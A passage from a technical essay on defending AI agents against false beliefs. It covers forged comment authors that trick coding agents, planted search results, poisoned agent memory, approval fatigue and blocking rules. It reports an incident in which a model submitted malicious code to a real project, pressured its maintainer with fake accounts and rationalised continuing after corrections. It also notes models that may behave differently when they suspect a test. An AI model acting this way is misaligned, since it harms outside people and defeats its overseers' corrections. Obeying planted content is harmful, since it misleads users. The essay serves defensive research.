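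Those results are only partly evidence for tracking origins. When the researchers removed components one at a time, they found that most of the security came from comparing effects with the user's request. The version they tested could also restore an authorised call that the origin check would have blocked, so it lacked the full guarantee they prove for a stricter version. An adaptive search for attacks outside the user's authority failed in all 30 attempts, which is encouraging, but the test was small.

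Tracking where data came from can also make ordinary work look suspicious. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to transfer money to Alice, where the agent has to look up her account number. The researchers built 24 pairs of cases with identical transfers, in which the required value came from the user in one case and from a legitimate tool in the other. They calculated a score, used by some defences, that measures how much the user's request supports an action compared with outside text. In all 24 pairs, getting the value from the tool made the transfer look more like an attack. On average, this harmless change moved the score further than replacing the action with one the user had not authorised.

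This score measures influence, not provenance, but a crude provenance label would have the same problem. A policy based only on whether a value came from outside will block Alice's transfer. A better policy specifies which source may supply which field. For example, an account number may come from the bank's list of saved payees but not from the body of an email.

### Why user approval failed

When CaMeL's policy doesn't allow an action, it can ask the user for approval. This fallback may not be safe, because four of the products in the demonstrations also asked for approval and the attacks still worked.

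Claude in Chrome told the user that it wanted to click something on the page, but not what or why. A user who expected it to open more reviews couldn't tell that it was about to buy the product. The three coding agents gave more information, but it was just as misleading. They showed the command with the model's reasoning, which presented the command as the repair the maintainer had recommended, exactly what the developer had asked for. When an agent was about to merge the malicious change, its reasoning also made the change appear to have passed review.

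The developer was also watching but had no independent information, because everything on the screen about who wrote the comment came from the model that had misread it. A developer who opened the GitHub page would have seen the real author, but having to do this every time defeats the purpose of using an agent.

Another well-known weakness of approval is that people who get too many requests start agreeing to all of them. Willison notes that even Troy Hunt, a security researcher, fell for a fraudulent email in 2025 while tired from jet lag. Fewer requests would reduce fatigue but wouldn't have helped here, since even an alert developer could reasonably have approved the command. The request needed to include facts the software had retrieved itself, such as "Author of this comment: new_user_88. Role in the project: none."

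### Reading the disputed field through a parser

Software can get those facts by fetching the comment again without involving the model:

1. The agent gives the ID of the comment it is relying on and the command it wants to run.
2. The software requests that comment from GitHub and splits the response with a parser.
3. It checks that the author field names a maintainer.
4. It checks that the command appears in the text of that same comment.
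5. If either check fails, or no comment has that ID, it blocks the command.

The forged author's name is inside the body of the stranger's comment, so the parser returns the stranger's name as the author. Step 4 is needed because a forgery could carry the ID of a comment that the maintainer did write. The author would then be right, but that comment wouldn't contain the command.

For the false review, the software fetches the actual code change, has the agent review it in a fresh context without the description, and merges only the version the agent reviewed. The check for the false payment in the account history, which random field names didn't stop, is simpler. The software adds up the parsed list of payments itself and gives the agent the total.

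Each check requires one more request to the service but no call to a model. A developer also has to specify in advance, for every tool, which fields identify people or accounts and how to look them up.

The closest measured system is described in *SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, November 2026). Before a tool result becomes text for the model, software reads fields such as an email's sender or a payment's recipient and lists the addresses and accounts it finds there. The agent may send something to a target if the user named that target, or if the target is on the list and doesn't also appear in free text. Some fixed rules cover other cases, such as a contact the user described indirectly, and a separate model reviews certain refusals.

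On AgentDojo, SPILLWAY added less than half a second and less than one model call per task on average. With three models, agents completed 52.2% of ordinary tasks, compared with 54.0% without the defence. None of the 2,847 standard attacks sent anything to an attacker's target. These were instruction injections, but the same check should stop many forged senders, because an address that appears only in the body of an email never gets onto the list. Running Choi and colleagues' 108 attacks against SPILLWAY would be a worthwhile test of this.

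Parsing works only for facts that have their own field. A supplier's bill often has the account number in its text, where a parser can't distinguish the supplier's words from an attacker's. Lim and colleagues had this problem with the task "pay the bill". Their reviewing model approved a transfer to the attacker's account until they also removed suspicious passages from the text, including claims that a payee's account had changed. For payments, it is safer to look up the account number in the saved payees and use the bill only for the amount.

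The check also fails if the attacker legitimately appears in a trusted field. Anyone who emails the user is a real sender, so their address goes onto SPILLWAY's list. A parser can show who wrote a message, but not whether that person is honest or the message is correct.

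## Checking outside information that no internal record can settle

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy the cheapest ticket for a flight. A website sells one for £100, and its owner falsely promises to refund 90% of the price after three days. The agent reads the page correctly, a parser confirms which site it came from, and nothing changes before the payment. A receipt can prove that the agent received the promise, and a provenance label can identify the website, but neither can show that the promise is false. Checking the rules about balances can't show this either, because the payment satisfies them all.

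*Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) uses a promise like this as an example of an attack by content, which misleads an agent with false, biased or incomplete information. In a data injection, the attacker makes text look as if it came from a source the agent trusts. An attacker using content alone can lie without disguising the source, so there is no forgery to detect.

### Fact-checking in five steps

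Filters that look for commands miss such an attack, just as they miss data injections. Wording is little help either, since true and false claims often look alike. Schlichtkrull cites evidence that even human experts do no better than chance at detecting bad intentions from a text alone. An agent also can't refuse to be persuaded by what it reads, because it searches the web to learn things it doesn't know. Schlichtkrull concludes that agents need outside evidence about the claims they find, and proposes borrowing five steps from research on automated fact-checking:

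1. **Choose which claims to check.** The refund promise affects which ticket is cheapest, so it matters more than the site's description of the seats.
2. **Find evidence.** The agent looks for customers who received refunds and for earlier fact-checks, which are useful because false claims tend to recur.
3. **Judge the sources.** The agent finds out who runs the website and whether the reviewers have any connection to it.
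4. **Decide what to believe.** This step needs rules for cases where the evidence is missing or contradictory.
5. **Explain the decision.** The user learns which claims the agent accepted or rejected, and why.

### A test that supplied the evidence

Schlichtkrull asked 19 models whether an agent should pass a piece of information on to its user. The test used 60 false or misleading items, ten each on charity, finance, healthcare, law, politics and useless products. One advertised an investment service with returns of 8–12% a month. In some runs the model also received a fact-check that refuted the item, a warning about its source, or both.

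| What the model received | Lowest share passed on | Highest share passed on | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The item alone | 61.7% | 98.3% | 88% |
| The item and a fact-check | 3.3% | 76.7% | 39% |
| The item and a source warning | 0% | 50.0% | 15% |
| The item and both | 0% | 31.7% | 5% |

(The averages are simple means of the published figures for the 19 models.)

Fake charities were the hardest to resist. Without help, 18 of the 19 models passed on all ten, and the other passed on nine.

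The fact-checks and warnings came ready-made. Schlichtkrull prepared them in advance and added them to the prompt, so no model had to notice that a claim needed checking, search for evidence or judge who had written it. The experiment therefore tests only the fourth step, the decision. An agent that must find its own evidence will do worse. Schlichtkrull notes that the best fact-checking systems of 2024 got 60–65% of real claims right. If an average model found both aids for that share of the false items and nothing for the rest, it would still pass on 34–38% of them. For example, at 60%:

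$$0.60\times 5\%+0.40\times 88\%\approx 38\%.$$

Even this may be optimistic, because a fact-checking system can also wrongly confirm a lie.

Every item was bad, so a model that rejected everything would have had a perfect score. This matters most for source warnings, which helped every model more than fact-checks did. Anyone, including a dishonest competitor, can publish a warning, and *Voluntary Servitude* (2026) describes how attackers can use safety warnings to control agents. An agent should therefore check a warning before relying on it, as it would any other claim.

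### Agents that do their own searches

The models in that experiment date from 2025 or earlier. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, tested 13 newer ones that ran their own searches. Users asked for advice on health, finance, law or consumer technology, and the researchers planted pages at the top of real search results. The share of cases in which agents recommended what the attacker wanted ranged from 0% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 31.4% (Gemini 3 Flash) and averaged 13.4%. These figures aren't directly comparable with Schlichtkrull's, because recommending an unfamiliar product takes more conviction than passing on an item, but they suggest some models can now resist many planted claims without help.

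More searching didn't always mean better results. DeepSeek V4 Pro made 4.9 searches per case and endorsed 9.1% of the planted claims, while GPT-5.4-mini made 1.4 and endorsed 0.8%. GPT-5.4-mini apparently relied on what it had learned in training, which won't work for anything that happened afterward. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often flagged planted pages as possibly coordinated and based its answers on the other pages. A prompt that told agents to examine and compare their sources cut the attackers' success rate by 7 to 11 percentage points on the three models tested, but the rate was still between 6% and 25%.

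Chen and colleagues also measured how often models wrongly reject true information, in a small test about add-ons for OpenClaw, a real open-source agent. With no attack, Claude Sonnet 4.6 dismissed OpenClaw or its add-ons as fake or unsafe in eight of ten cases, while GPT-5.4-mini never did. When the researchers planted pages about an invented add-on, Claude rejected it every time and GPT-5.4-mini gave the user the command to install it every time. Any test of fact-checking should therefore include true claims as well as false ones.

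### When three sources are really one

The obvious way to check a claim is to see whether other sources agree. Suppose that three sources are each wrong about such claims 10% of the time. If they gathered their information independently, the chance that all three are wrong is

$$0.1\times 0.1\times 0.1=0.001,$$

or 0.1%. If all three copied one origin, they are all wrong whenever it is, which is 10% of the time. Even a small chance of copying removes most of the benefit. With a 20% chance that the three share an origin, the risk is

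$$0.2\times 0.1+0.8\times 0.001\approx 2.1\%,$$

about twenty times the figure for independent sources.

Copying is common among news articles. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) used software to compare 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019. The software linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy from another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample contained only some of the articles in the archive. In a labelled sample of linked pairs, most of the real copies came from news agencies, newspapers with the same owner or licensed content.

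Language models often treat copies of a report as independent confirmation. Metales and colleagues showed models false claims about invented people. Phi4, a small model, accepted 21% of the false claims after one report and 90% after three identical reports from different outlets. Adding a note that all three came from the same news agency story had no significant effect on phi4. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 64% of the false claims after one report without a note, but after three reports with the note, it rejected every claim, true or false. It seems to have treated the note as a warning, when it should have counted the three reports as one. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) finds a similar problem in medicine, where models gave too much weight to multiple publications from the same clinical trial. Software should therefore combine the copies before the model sees them.

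Planted information is more likely to mislead an agent when it appears to come from several sources than when one source is repeated. In Chen and colleagues' tests with Gemini 3 Flash, repeating one planted source made little difference, but the attack's success rate rose from 39% with one source to 55% with two apparently separate sources and 77% with three. An attacker can easily make sources look separate by publishing a few pages under different names.

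### Looking for a common origin

*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) gives a useful rule. Sources are independent if they rest on separate acts of gathering evidence, such as different interviews, measurements or datasets. The number of websites is irrelevant. Several clues can show that two reports share an origin:

- **Credits and citations.** A news agency's name, a link or a quotation from a press release may lead directly to the origin.
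- **Matching text.** Software that compared short runs of words found 92% of lightly edited reprints in Metales and colleagues' tests, but none of the articles that a language model had reworded.
- **Names, numbers and quotations.** Independent reporters usually add details of their own. When Metales and colleagues flagged any later report in which fewer than 40% of these details were new, they caught 91% of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged one of 100 independent pairs. But the method recognised only 17% of pairs in which journalists had worked from the same source, because journalists often add details to agency stories and press releases.
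- **Ownership, timing and shared mistakes.** Two sites may have the same owner, publish within hours of each other or repeat the same wrong figure. Metales and colleagues recommend these clues but did not test them.

Metales and colleagues then inserted claims into real news articles, grouped the articles that seemed to share an origin, and showed phi4 only one article from each group.

| How the lie spread | Lies accepted with all reports shown | Lies accepted with one report per group |
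|---|---|---|
| Reprints | 57% | 9% |
| AI rewrites | 67% | 14% |
| AI rewrites with invented details | 67% | 34% |
| Two sources that coordinated the lie | 62% | 61% |

The share of true claims that phi4 accepted fell by only 2.4 percentage points. The result for reprints looks somewhat better than it should, because the researchers had used the same text-matching software to find those reprints.

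The last row is the most worrying because two liars who agree on a story but write their own reports leave no copying to detect. The agent then needs a source that the attacker can't write to, such as an official register of licensed travel companies. More AI reviewers can't replace that source if they share a model family, a search index or a tool, as *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) warns.

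### False claims saved to memory

A false claim can also persist after the task in which the agent read it. If the agent saves the note "this site refunds 90% of the fare", it may find the note a month later and treat it as something it learned from experience. The note may still include the website's name, but nothing in it shows that the only evidence was the owner's promise.

*Zombie Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) studies a more aggressive version of this problem. An agent reads a malicious page during an ordinary task, and its normal memory update saves part of the text. In a later, unrelated session, the software returns that text to the agent's context. A filter that inspects only new web pages misses the text because it now comes from the agent's own memory. The attack in the paper planted instructions, but a false fact can be planted the same way.

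Plain false statements in an agent's memory can make it much less accurate. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) added 360 of them to an agent's stored conversations, where they made up 1.2% of the entries. One said that the user had 15 Spotify playlists instead of 20. The agent's accuracy on 120 questions that the false statements targeted fell from 85% to 30%. A screening system that had caught 83% of hidden instructions in another test blocked none of the 360 statements, because nothing in their wording showed that they were false.

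*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models and found that a false memory, once in the context, shaped the agent's behaviour in 60% to 89% of related tasks. Memories can also go wrong without an attacker. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) describes an experiment that repeatedly fed an agent's activity log back into its memory. The model that maintained the memory created 171 records of permission based only on those log lines, compared with 4 in a control test.

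### Storing the source and checking again

Each memory should include where the claim came from, when the agent read it and what checks it has passed. The agent shouldn't write the source label itself, because when it summarises a web page in its own words, the summary can look like its own knowledge (Louck, 2026, *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*). Louck's software instead assigns the label according to the channel that delivered the text, and any later summary inherits the lowest level of trust among its sources.

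Under Louck's rules, a note from an untrusted source can inform an answer, but it can't determine a payee or another important detail of an action unless two independent trusted sources confirm the detail or the user approves that exact action. Extra copies of the same web page don't count as independent sources. In Louck's tests, attacks that disguised a note's origin succeeded up to 68% of the time against other defences and never against this one. The guarantee depends on correct labels, and it doesn't stop false notes from influencing answers.

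The label shouldn't decide what the agent remembers, since a claim from an untrusted source can still be true. Karunanidhi tried ranking memories from untrusted sources lower. A small penalty had no measurable effect on the attack, while a larger one raised accuracy from 30% to 47.5%. But when the correct answers had come from untrusted sources, the larger penalty cut accuracy from 86% to 4%, because the agent never retrieved them. The agent should instead keep the memory and use its label to decide when to check it again.

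When the agent recalls a claim that an action depends on, the software should reopen the original source and look for an independent one. Reopening the source shows whether the agent copied the claim correctly and whether the source has since changed. Checking whether the claim is true requires other evidence. The software should record the result of the check, but it shouldn't count one memory as confirmation of another. *ElephantBroker* (2026) describes a memory system that partly allows this. The system multiplies an unverified fact's confidence score by 0.5, or by 0.7 if the fact is linked to another stored fact that supports it. An attacker who planted two false facts might be able to use each to support the other.

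### Choosing which claims to check

Checking every claim would make most agents too slow and expensive to use. If an agent reads 200 claims during a task and each check takes ten seconds, checking them all takes over half an hour. Schlichtkrull accepts that fact-checking adds delay and cost, and proposes focusing it where it matters most.

Few of those 200 claims affect what the agent does. If a payment depends on three of them, checking those takes 30 seconds. The agent can rank them by how much harm a false claim would cause and whether anyone could undo the action:

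| Claim | What happens if it is false | Can the user undo it? | Sensible check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A café opens at nine | The user waits outside | No, but little is lost | None |
| A hotel offers free cancellation | The user may lose the price of the room | Sometimes | Read the terms on the booking page |
| A website refunds 90% of a fare | The ticket costs £100 instead of £10 | Probably not | Find independent evidence, or ignore the refund when comparing prices |
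| A new disaster charity is genuine | A fraudster gets the donation | Rarely | Look it up in an official register and ask the user |

One option in the third row, comparing tickets at their full price, takes almost no effort. The agent still has to check that the seller is genuine, but it doesn't need to predict whether a stranger will pay a promised refund.

Research on mathematics problems gives some support for selective checking. In *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026), a method that checked only 3% of a model's answers to one set of problems was about one percentage point more accurate than checking them all, and used 91% less text for the checks. Unnecessary checks can lead a model to replace a right answer with a wrong one. But giving the model more room to reason before its first answer worked equally well. The result also may not carry over to claims that need outside evidence,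 because a mathematics problem contains everything needed to solve it.

Ranking can also fail because the stakes change. An agent may reasonably skip checking a supplier's address when it is only describing the company, then use the same address a month later to send expensive goods. The software should rank a claim again each time an action depends on it.

Charity appeals are especially difficult to verify because people donate most just after a disaster, before reliable evidence about new charities has appeared online. An agent that finds no evidence of fraud in the first few hours has learned very little. It could suggest an established charity that works in the same area, so the user can help immediately without relying on the unverified appeal.

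## Deciding what to do when a check fails

The right response to a failed check depends on what the agent is about to do as well as on what it got wrong. Suppose an agent is about to pay 400 from an account that it believes holds 900, but a fresh reading shows 500. The account can still cover the payment, so the software can give the agent the right figure and let it continue. If the reading were 80, the software would have to stop the payment.

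| Response | When it suits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Read again | The value may be old, or a change may be in progress | The bank has not yet recorded a deposit |
| Return the correction to the agent | The agent misread or invented something, and its next step can do little harm | The agent reports five emails, but the trace shows three |
| Block the action | Acting on a false belief would be costly or permanent | A deletion list includes files outside the workspace |
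| Undo the action | The action has already run, and software can reverse it | A script has overwritten a settings file that has a saved copy |
| Ask a person | The sources disagree, or the answer depends on what the user wants | Two bookings both qualify for cancellation |
| Stop the run | The agent keeps trying a blocked action, or someone has altered the record | A receipt has an invalid signature |

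### False belief, stale source or wrong rule

A failed check shows only that two things disagree. The agent may be wrong, but the monitor may also have read an old copy, or the rule may be faulty. Software can usually find out which:

1. Read the fact again from the main record. If the mismatch disappears, the monitor had probably read an old copy or caught a change halfway through.
2. If it remains, compare the claim with the execution trace and the trace with the fresh reading, as with the bank balance earlier. A mismatch in the first comparison points to the agent, and one in the second to outdated data.
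3. If the claim, the trace and the fresh reading all agree, suspect the rule and test it on past actions known to be correct.

For example, a rule that caps refunds at 100 might block a refund of 140. If the order, the trace and the payment record all show that the customer paid 140, the agent is right and the rule needs to be fixed.

When there is no time to investigate a failed check, the response can depend on how reliable the check is. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) takes this approach with SilentGuard, which checks answers from online data services. Some services ignore a misnamed filter and return a plausible but wrong count. Suppose a catalogue has 100 human samples, of which 30 come from lungs. The counts for "lung" and "not lung" must add up to 100. If the service ignores the filter, both queries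 return 100 and the total is 200. As long as the data doesn't change between queries, this check fails only when an answer is wrong, so SilentGuard tries once more and then withholds the count.

SilentGuard also learns rules from past responses, and these rules can be wrong. It estimates the false alarm rate of a rule that has held in $n$ clean examples as $1/(n+2)$. If the estimate is above 1%, SilentGuard only warns the agent. So a learned rule needs 98 clean examples before it can withhold anything.

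### How often an alarm is right

Basu reported that NabaOS catches roughly 90% of false claims and raises a false alarm on roughly 4% of true ones. For a check with these rates, the share of alarms that are correct depends on the share of claims that are false.

| Out of 1,000 claims | 7% are false, as on tau2-bench | 1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| False claims flagged | 63 of 70 | 9 of 10 |
| True claims flagged | About 37 of 930 | About 40 of 990 |
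| Precision | 63% | About 19% |

The check works equally well in both columns, but with the more accurate agent, four out of five alarms are wrong.

A second, independent check of the flagged claims removes most of the false alarms. With the same error rates, it would flag about 8 of the 9 false claims but fewer than 2 of the 40 true ones, which raises the precision from 19% to 84%. But the two checks together catch only 81% of all false claims.

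Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar trade. In auto mode, a classifier reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. A fast first stage blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. When a slower second stage reviewed whatever the first had flagged, false alarms fell to 0.4% but misses rose to 17%. (The figures for misses come from only 52 real actions.)

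### The blocking rule

Let $p$ be the chance that a belief is false once the check has flagged it, $L$ the loss from acting on a false belief, and $C$ the cost of a needless block, including the delay. Allowing the action has an expected loss of $pL$, and blocking it has an expected cost of $(1-p)C$. Blocking is better when

$$pL>(1-p)C,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{L}{C}>\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

Blocking an action after a failed check is worthwhile only if the loss it would prevent exceeds the harm of a needless block multiplied by the number of false alarms per correct alarm. If 7% of claims are false, there are 37 false alarms for every 63 correct ones, so the loss must exceed about 0.6 times the harm of a needless block. If 1% are false, the loss must exceed about 4.4 times that harm.

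The table applies the rule to flagged actions, with invented estimates of the losses:

| Action | Loss if the belief is false | Cost of a needless block | Ratio | If 7% of claims are false | If 1% are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a folder that has no backup | 40 hours of work | 5 minutes | 480 | Block | Block |
| Move the folder to a recycle bin | 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 2 | Block | Allow |
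| Save a draft email | 1 minute | 5 minutes | 0.2 | Allow | Allow |

These estimates can be very rough, since a ratio of 480 would justify a block even if it were 100 times too high.

A passed check isn't enough to justify the permanent deletion. In the 7% case, about 900 claims pass the check and 7 of them are false, which is about 128 true claims for every false one. But the possible loss from the deletion is 480 times the loss from a block, so the rule still supports holding the deletion. Making the deletion reversible is better than holding every deletion, because it reduces the possible loss.

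For the draft email, the software can allow the save and put a note beside the doubtful sentence. It should apply the rule again before the agent sends the email, because a wrong price does far more harm in a message to 5,000 customers than in a draft.

### Whether a correction changes the action

Returning a correction takes little effort, but it helps only if the agent acts on it. In Dip and colleagues' tests, seven models gave a wrong count in 74.0% of runs with a faulty service. With a warning that the count had failed a check, they still gave a wrong one in 70.1%. The warning sharply lowered their stated confidence, but they usually reported the number anyway.

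Telling the models that they could answer "cannot be determined" cut the share of wrong answers after a warning to 18.2%, though it ranged from 0% for one model to 59% for another. When the software withheld the number, only 1.7% of answers were wrong. Most of the remaining answers gave no count, so withholding the number prevented errors but usually didn't lead to the correct count.

A warning may work better when it suggests another tool. The warnings in *Outcome Monitors* (2026) listed other tools that could do the same job, and raised the success rate on workflows with silent tool failures from 10.9% to 28.1%. Agents switched to a listed tool after 48.6% of the warnings.

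Feedback can also make an agent repeat its mistake. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested six small models and found that all of them became more likely to make a call after seeing it fail. They repeated the call exactly in 19% of cases. Most of the effect came from the text of the failed call in the context, so removing that text and describing the problem in other words may help.

### The AISI replay

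The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) studied a case in which correcting a false belief made no difference to a harmful action. In July 2026, AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. Internet access was on and the usual cyber safeguards were off, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

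*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes the worst run, in which the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The model had incorrectly stated that the maintainer was simulated. No real-world harm resulted.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed this moment with simulated tools in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They started from the summary that replaces a model's long context and added up to 16 clarifications, including that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They ran the model 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16, and separately asked it about the maintainer.

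With about four clarifications, the model began to answer more than half the time that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise, but its attack rate did not fall. Even with all 16, it continued the attack or prepared to in every run. A section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" worked much better than the facts alone, but the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

The model's actions may never have depended on what it believed about the maintainer, or the correction may not have lasted. When the researchers repeated their question after every turn, the model said more and more often that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence didn't support this. It often cited a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though many human developers keep such a file. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, meaning that the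 model reaches whatever conclusion lets it continue the task. A block would stop the attack under either explanation.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in situations where, when asked, they said it would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never did. It also showed more awareness that it might be in a test of its behaviour, so it could behave worse in real use. All of this evidence comes from hacking exercises, and the rates would probably differ for ordinary office work.

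### When a correction needs a block behind it

The blocking rule can include the chance that a correction works. If a correction prevents the harmful action in a share $c$ of cases, the expected loss from relying on it alone is $p(1-c)L$. A block is then worthwhile when

$$\frac{L}{C}>\frac{1-p}{p(1-c)}.$$

The plain warnings in the SilentGuard tests cut wrong answers by only about 5%, which would leave the threshold in the 7% case at about 0.6. With permission to abstain, the reduction was about 75%, which would raise the threshold to 2.4. For the permanent deletion, with its ratio of 480, a correction alone would be enough only if it worked about 99.9% of the time, far more often than any of the corrections above did.

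Correcting the agent's belief is enough when the agent is working on a draft or anything else that is easy to fix. Before a deletion, a payment or a message to outsiders, the software should also hold the action until a fresh reading shows that its preconditions are true. A correct statement from the agent isn't enough to release the action, since Mythos 5 often gave one and attacked anyway.

A block should come with an explanation. *LEANGUARD* (2026) compared bare refusals with refusals that named the missing requirement. The explanations cut the number of blocked calls from 983 to 719 and raised the share of refused actions that agents completed after meeting the requirement from 5.5% to 9.1%. This fits JevAct's results, where objections often led agents to a better proposal.

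A badly designed block can lead to more blocks. *When the Governor Becomes the Disturbance* (2026) describes a monitor that caused a tool error by intervening, then treated that error as a reason to block the next attempt. This reduced the number of tasks agents completed. Making the monitor back off restored success in some tests, but doing so would be dangerous when an agent is trying to delete something permanently. It would be safer to keep blocking such deletions and stop counting errors the monitor caused as evidence against the agent.

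Retries also need a limit. Anthropic's auto mode lets the agent look for a safer approach after each block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode asks the user, or ends the run if no user is present.

### Undoing the action

Undoing an agent's action works only if someone has prepared for it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 40% of the cases where the outcome was known, nobody could fully reverse the harm.

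The YoloFS system holds every file change in a separate area until the user accepts it, and saves a snapshot after each command. Its test used 11 tasks in which a routine command had a hidden destructive effect, such as a clean-up script that also deleted documentation. After each command, the agent saw a list of the files that had actually changed. In eight tasks, the agent recognised the damage and undid it. In the other three, it accepted the damage as normal, including the deletion of a source folder during a deployment. The original files survived in all 11 tasks because the user had not yet accepted the changes.

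This is a good model for other tools because it lets the agent correct itself but doesn't rely on the agent to do so. It also reduces interruptions. On routine file tasks, users had to step in an average of 0.4 times per task, compared with 0.9 for the same agent without YoloFS. But a snapshot can't undo a password leak, so YoloFS asks for permission before the agent reads sensitive files.

### Asking a person

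Asking a person is a natural last resort, but people become less careful when an agent asks too often. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Perplexity and Anthropic identify this approval fatigue as a core vulnerability.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the company ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

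The testers had less to lose because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic was making the case for its own product. Even so, the decline within sessions is hard to dismiss. Low precision probably makes the decline worse, because a user who approves everything is usually right when four out of five alarms are false.

Auto mode can't replace a check on the agent's beliefs because its classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the tool results. If the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the job's ID came from a real query or the agent made it up.

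Asking people for approval less often does not by itself make them careful. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. When participants had to approve every action individually, about 40% of these excessive actions went ahead. Other participants wrote standing rules in advance, which cut the number of requests from 18 to about 11, but about 60% of the excessive actions went ahead, mostly because participants had chosen "ask me" as the rule and then said yes.

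How users respond to an approval request may depend on what it tells them. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans an agent presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Interviews and surveys can't establish how much of that difference comes from fatigue, but a plan does show what the agent is trying to achieve. A request about a failed check should show the disputed fact, the independent reading and what will happen if the user approves. A request based on the agent's own account can mislead even an attentive user. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) recommends letting users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. Otherwise, an agent refused permission to delete a folder with one command might try another.

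### Testing the checker with planted faults

The arithmetic above requires the checker's error rates, and daily use doesn't reveal them because nobody sees the errors it misses. A company can measure them by planting faults:

1. Choose a task that the agent completes correctly. *SSCBench* (2026) runs a fault only on models that have first solved the clean version, since a failure might otherwise have nothing to do with the fault.
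2. Plant one fault, and repeat this for every kind: invented, misread, outdated and forged values, and facts that change just before the action. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) tests plausible wrong values separately because they cause no ordinary error message.
3. Keep an unaltered version of the same run as a control.
4. Log when each fault takes effect, as *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) does, and keep the log where the checker can't read it. A fault that never took effect isn't a miss.
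5. Count the misses for each kind of fault, and count the false alarms on the controls separately.

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) tested a checker called Sauron on 637 pairs of runs, each with one clean run and one faulty run, covering 13 kinds of planted fault. Sauron caught 97% of the faults and flagged 2% of the clean runs. Half the runs were faulty, so 98% of its alarms were correct. If only 1% of runs were faulty in real use, 33% of its alarms would be correct at the same error rates. A company should therefore use planted faults to measure a checker's error rates, but use real work to estimate how often faults occur.

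Thorough checking also takes time and money. In another test, Sauron used GPT-5.6 Sol to check an average of 26 requirements per run, at a cost of about $3 per run. Ten sampled runs took just under two minutes each. That is reasonable for a final review but too slow to do before every action.

Each kind of fault needs many tests. By the same formula as for the 108 attacks on CaMeL, a checker that catches 20 faults out of 20 could still have a true miss rate of up to 14%. Lowering this limit to 5% takes about 60 faults without a miss. An alarm that comes after the payment should also count as a miss. *SSCBench* examines whether contrary evidence arrives before the agent first relies on the false fact.

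The test should include faults in the source of ground truth, such as a database copy that is a day old. *An LLM agent for end-to-end computational materials discovery* (2026) simulated similar faults in programs that check crystal structure files. In batches of 200 files, the researchers altered the programs' results so that 20 faulty structures passed, or so that 6 or 12 valid ones failed. They also included 15 unaltered batches, some with genuine but odd-looking statistics, as controls that show whether a system also rejects good data.

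The company should repeat the test whenever it changes the model. A new model makes different mistakes and may respond differently to the same warning, as the range from 0% to 59% in the SilentGuard tests shows. The faults should look like ordinary work, since newer models more often treat a task as a possible test. The results should include whether the wrong payment went out, because the agent can send it even after the checker correctly raises an alarm.
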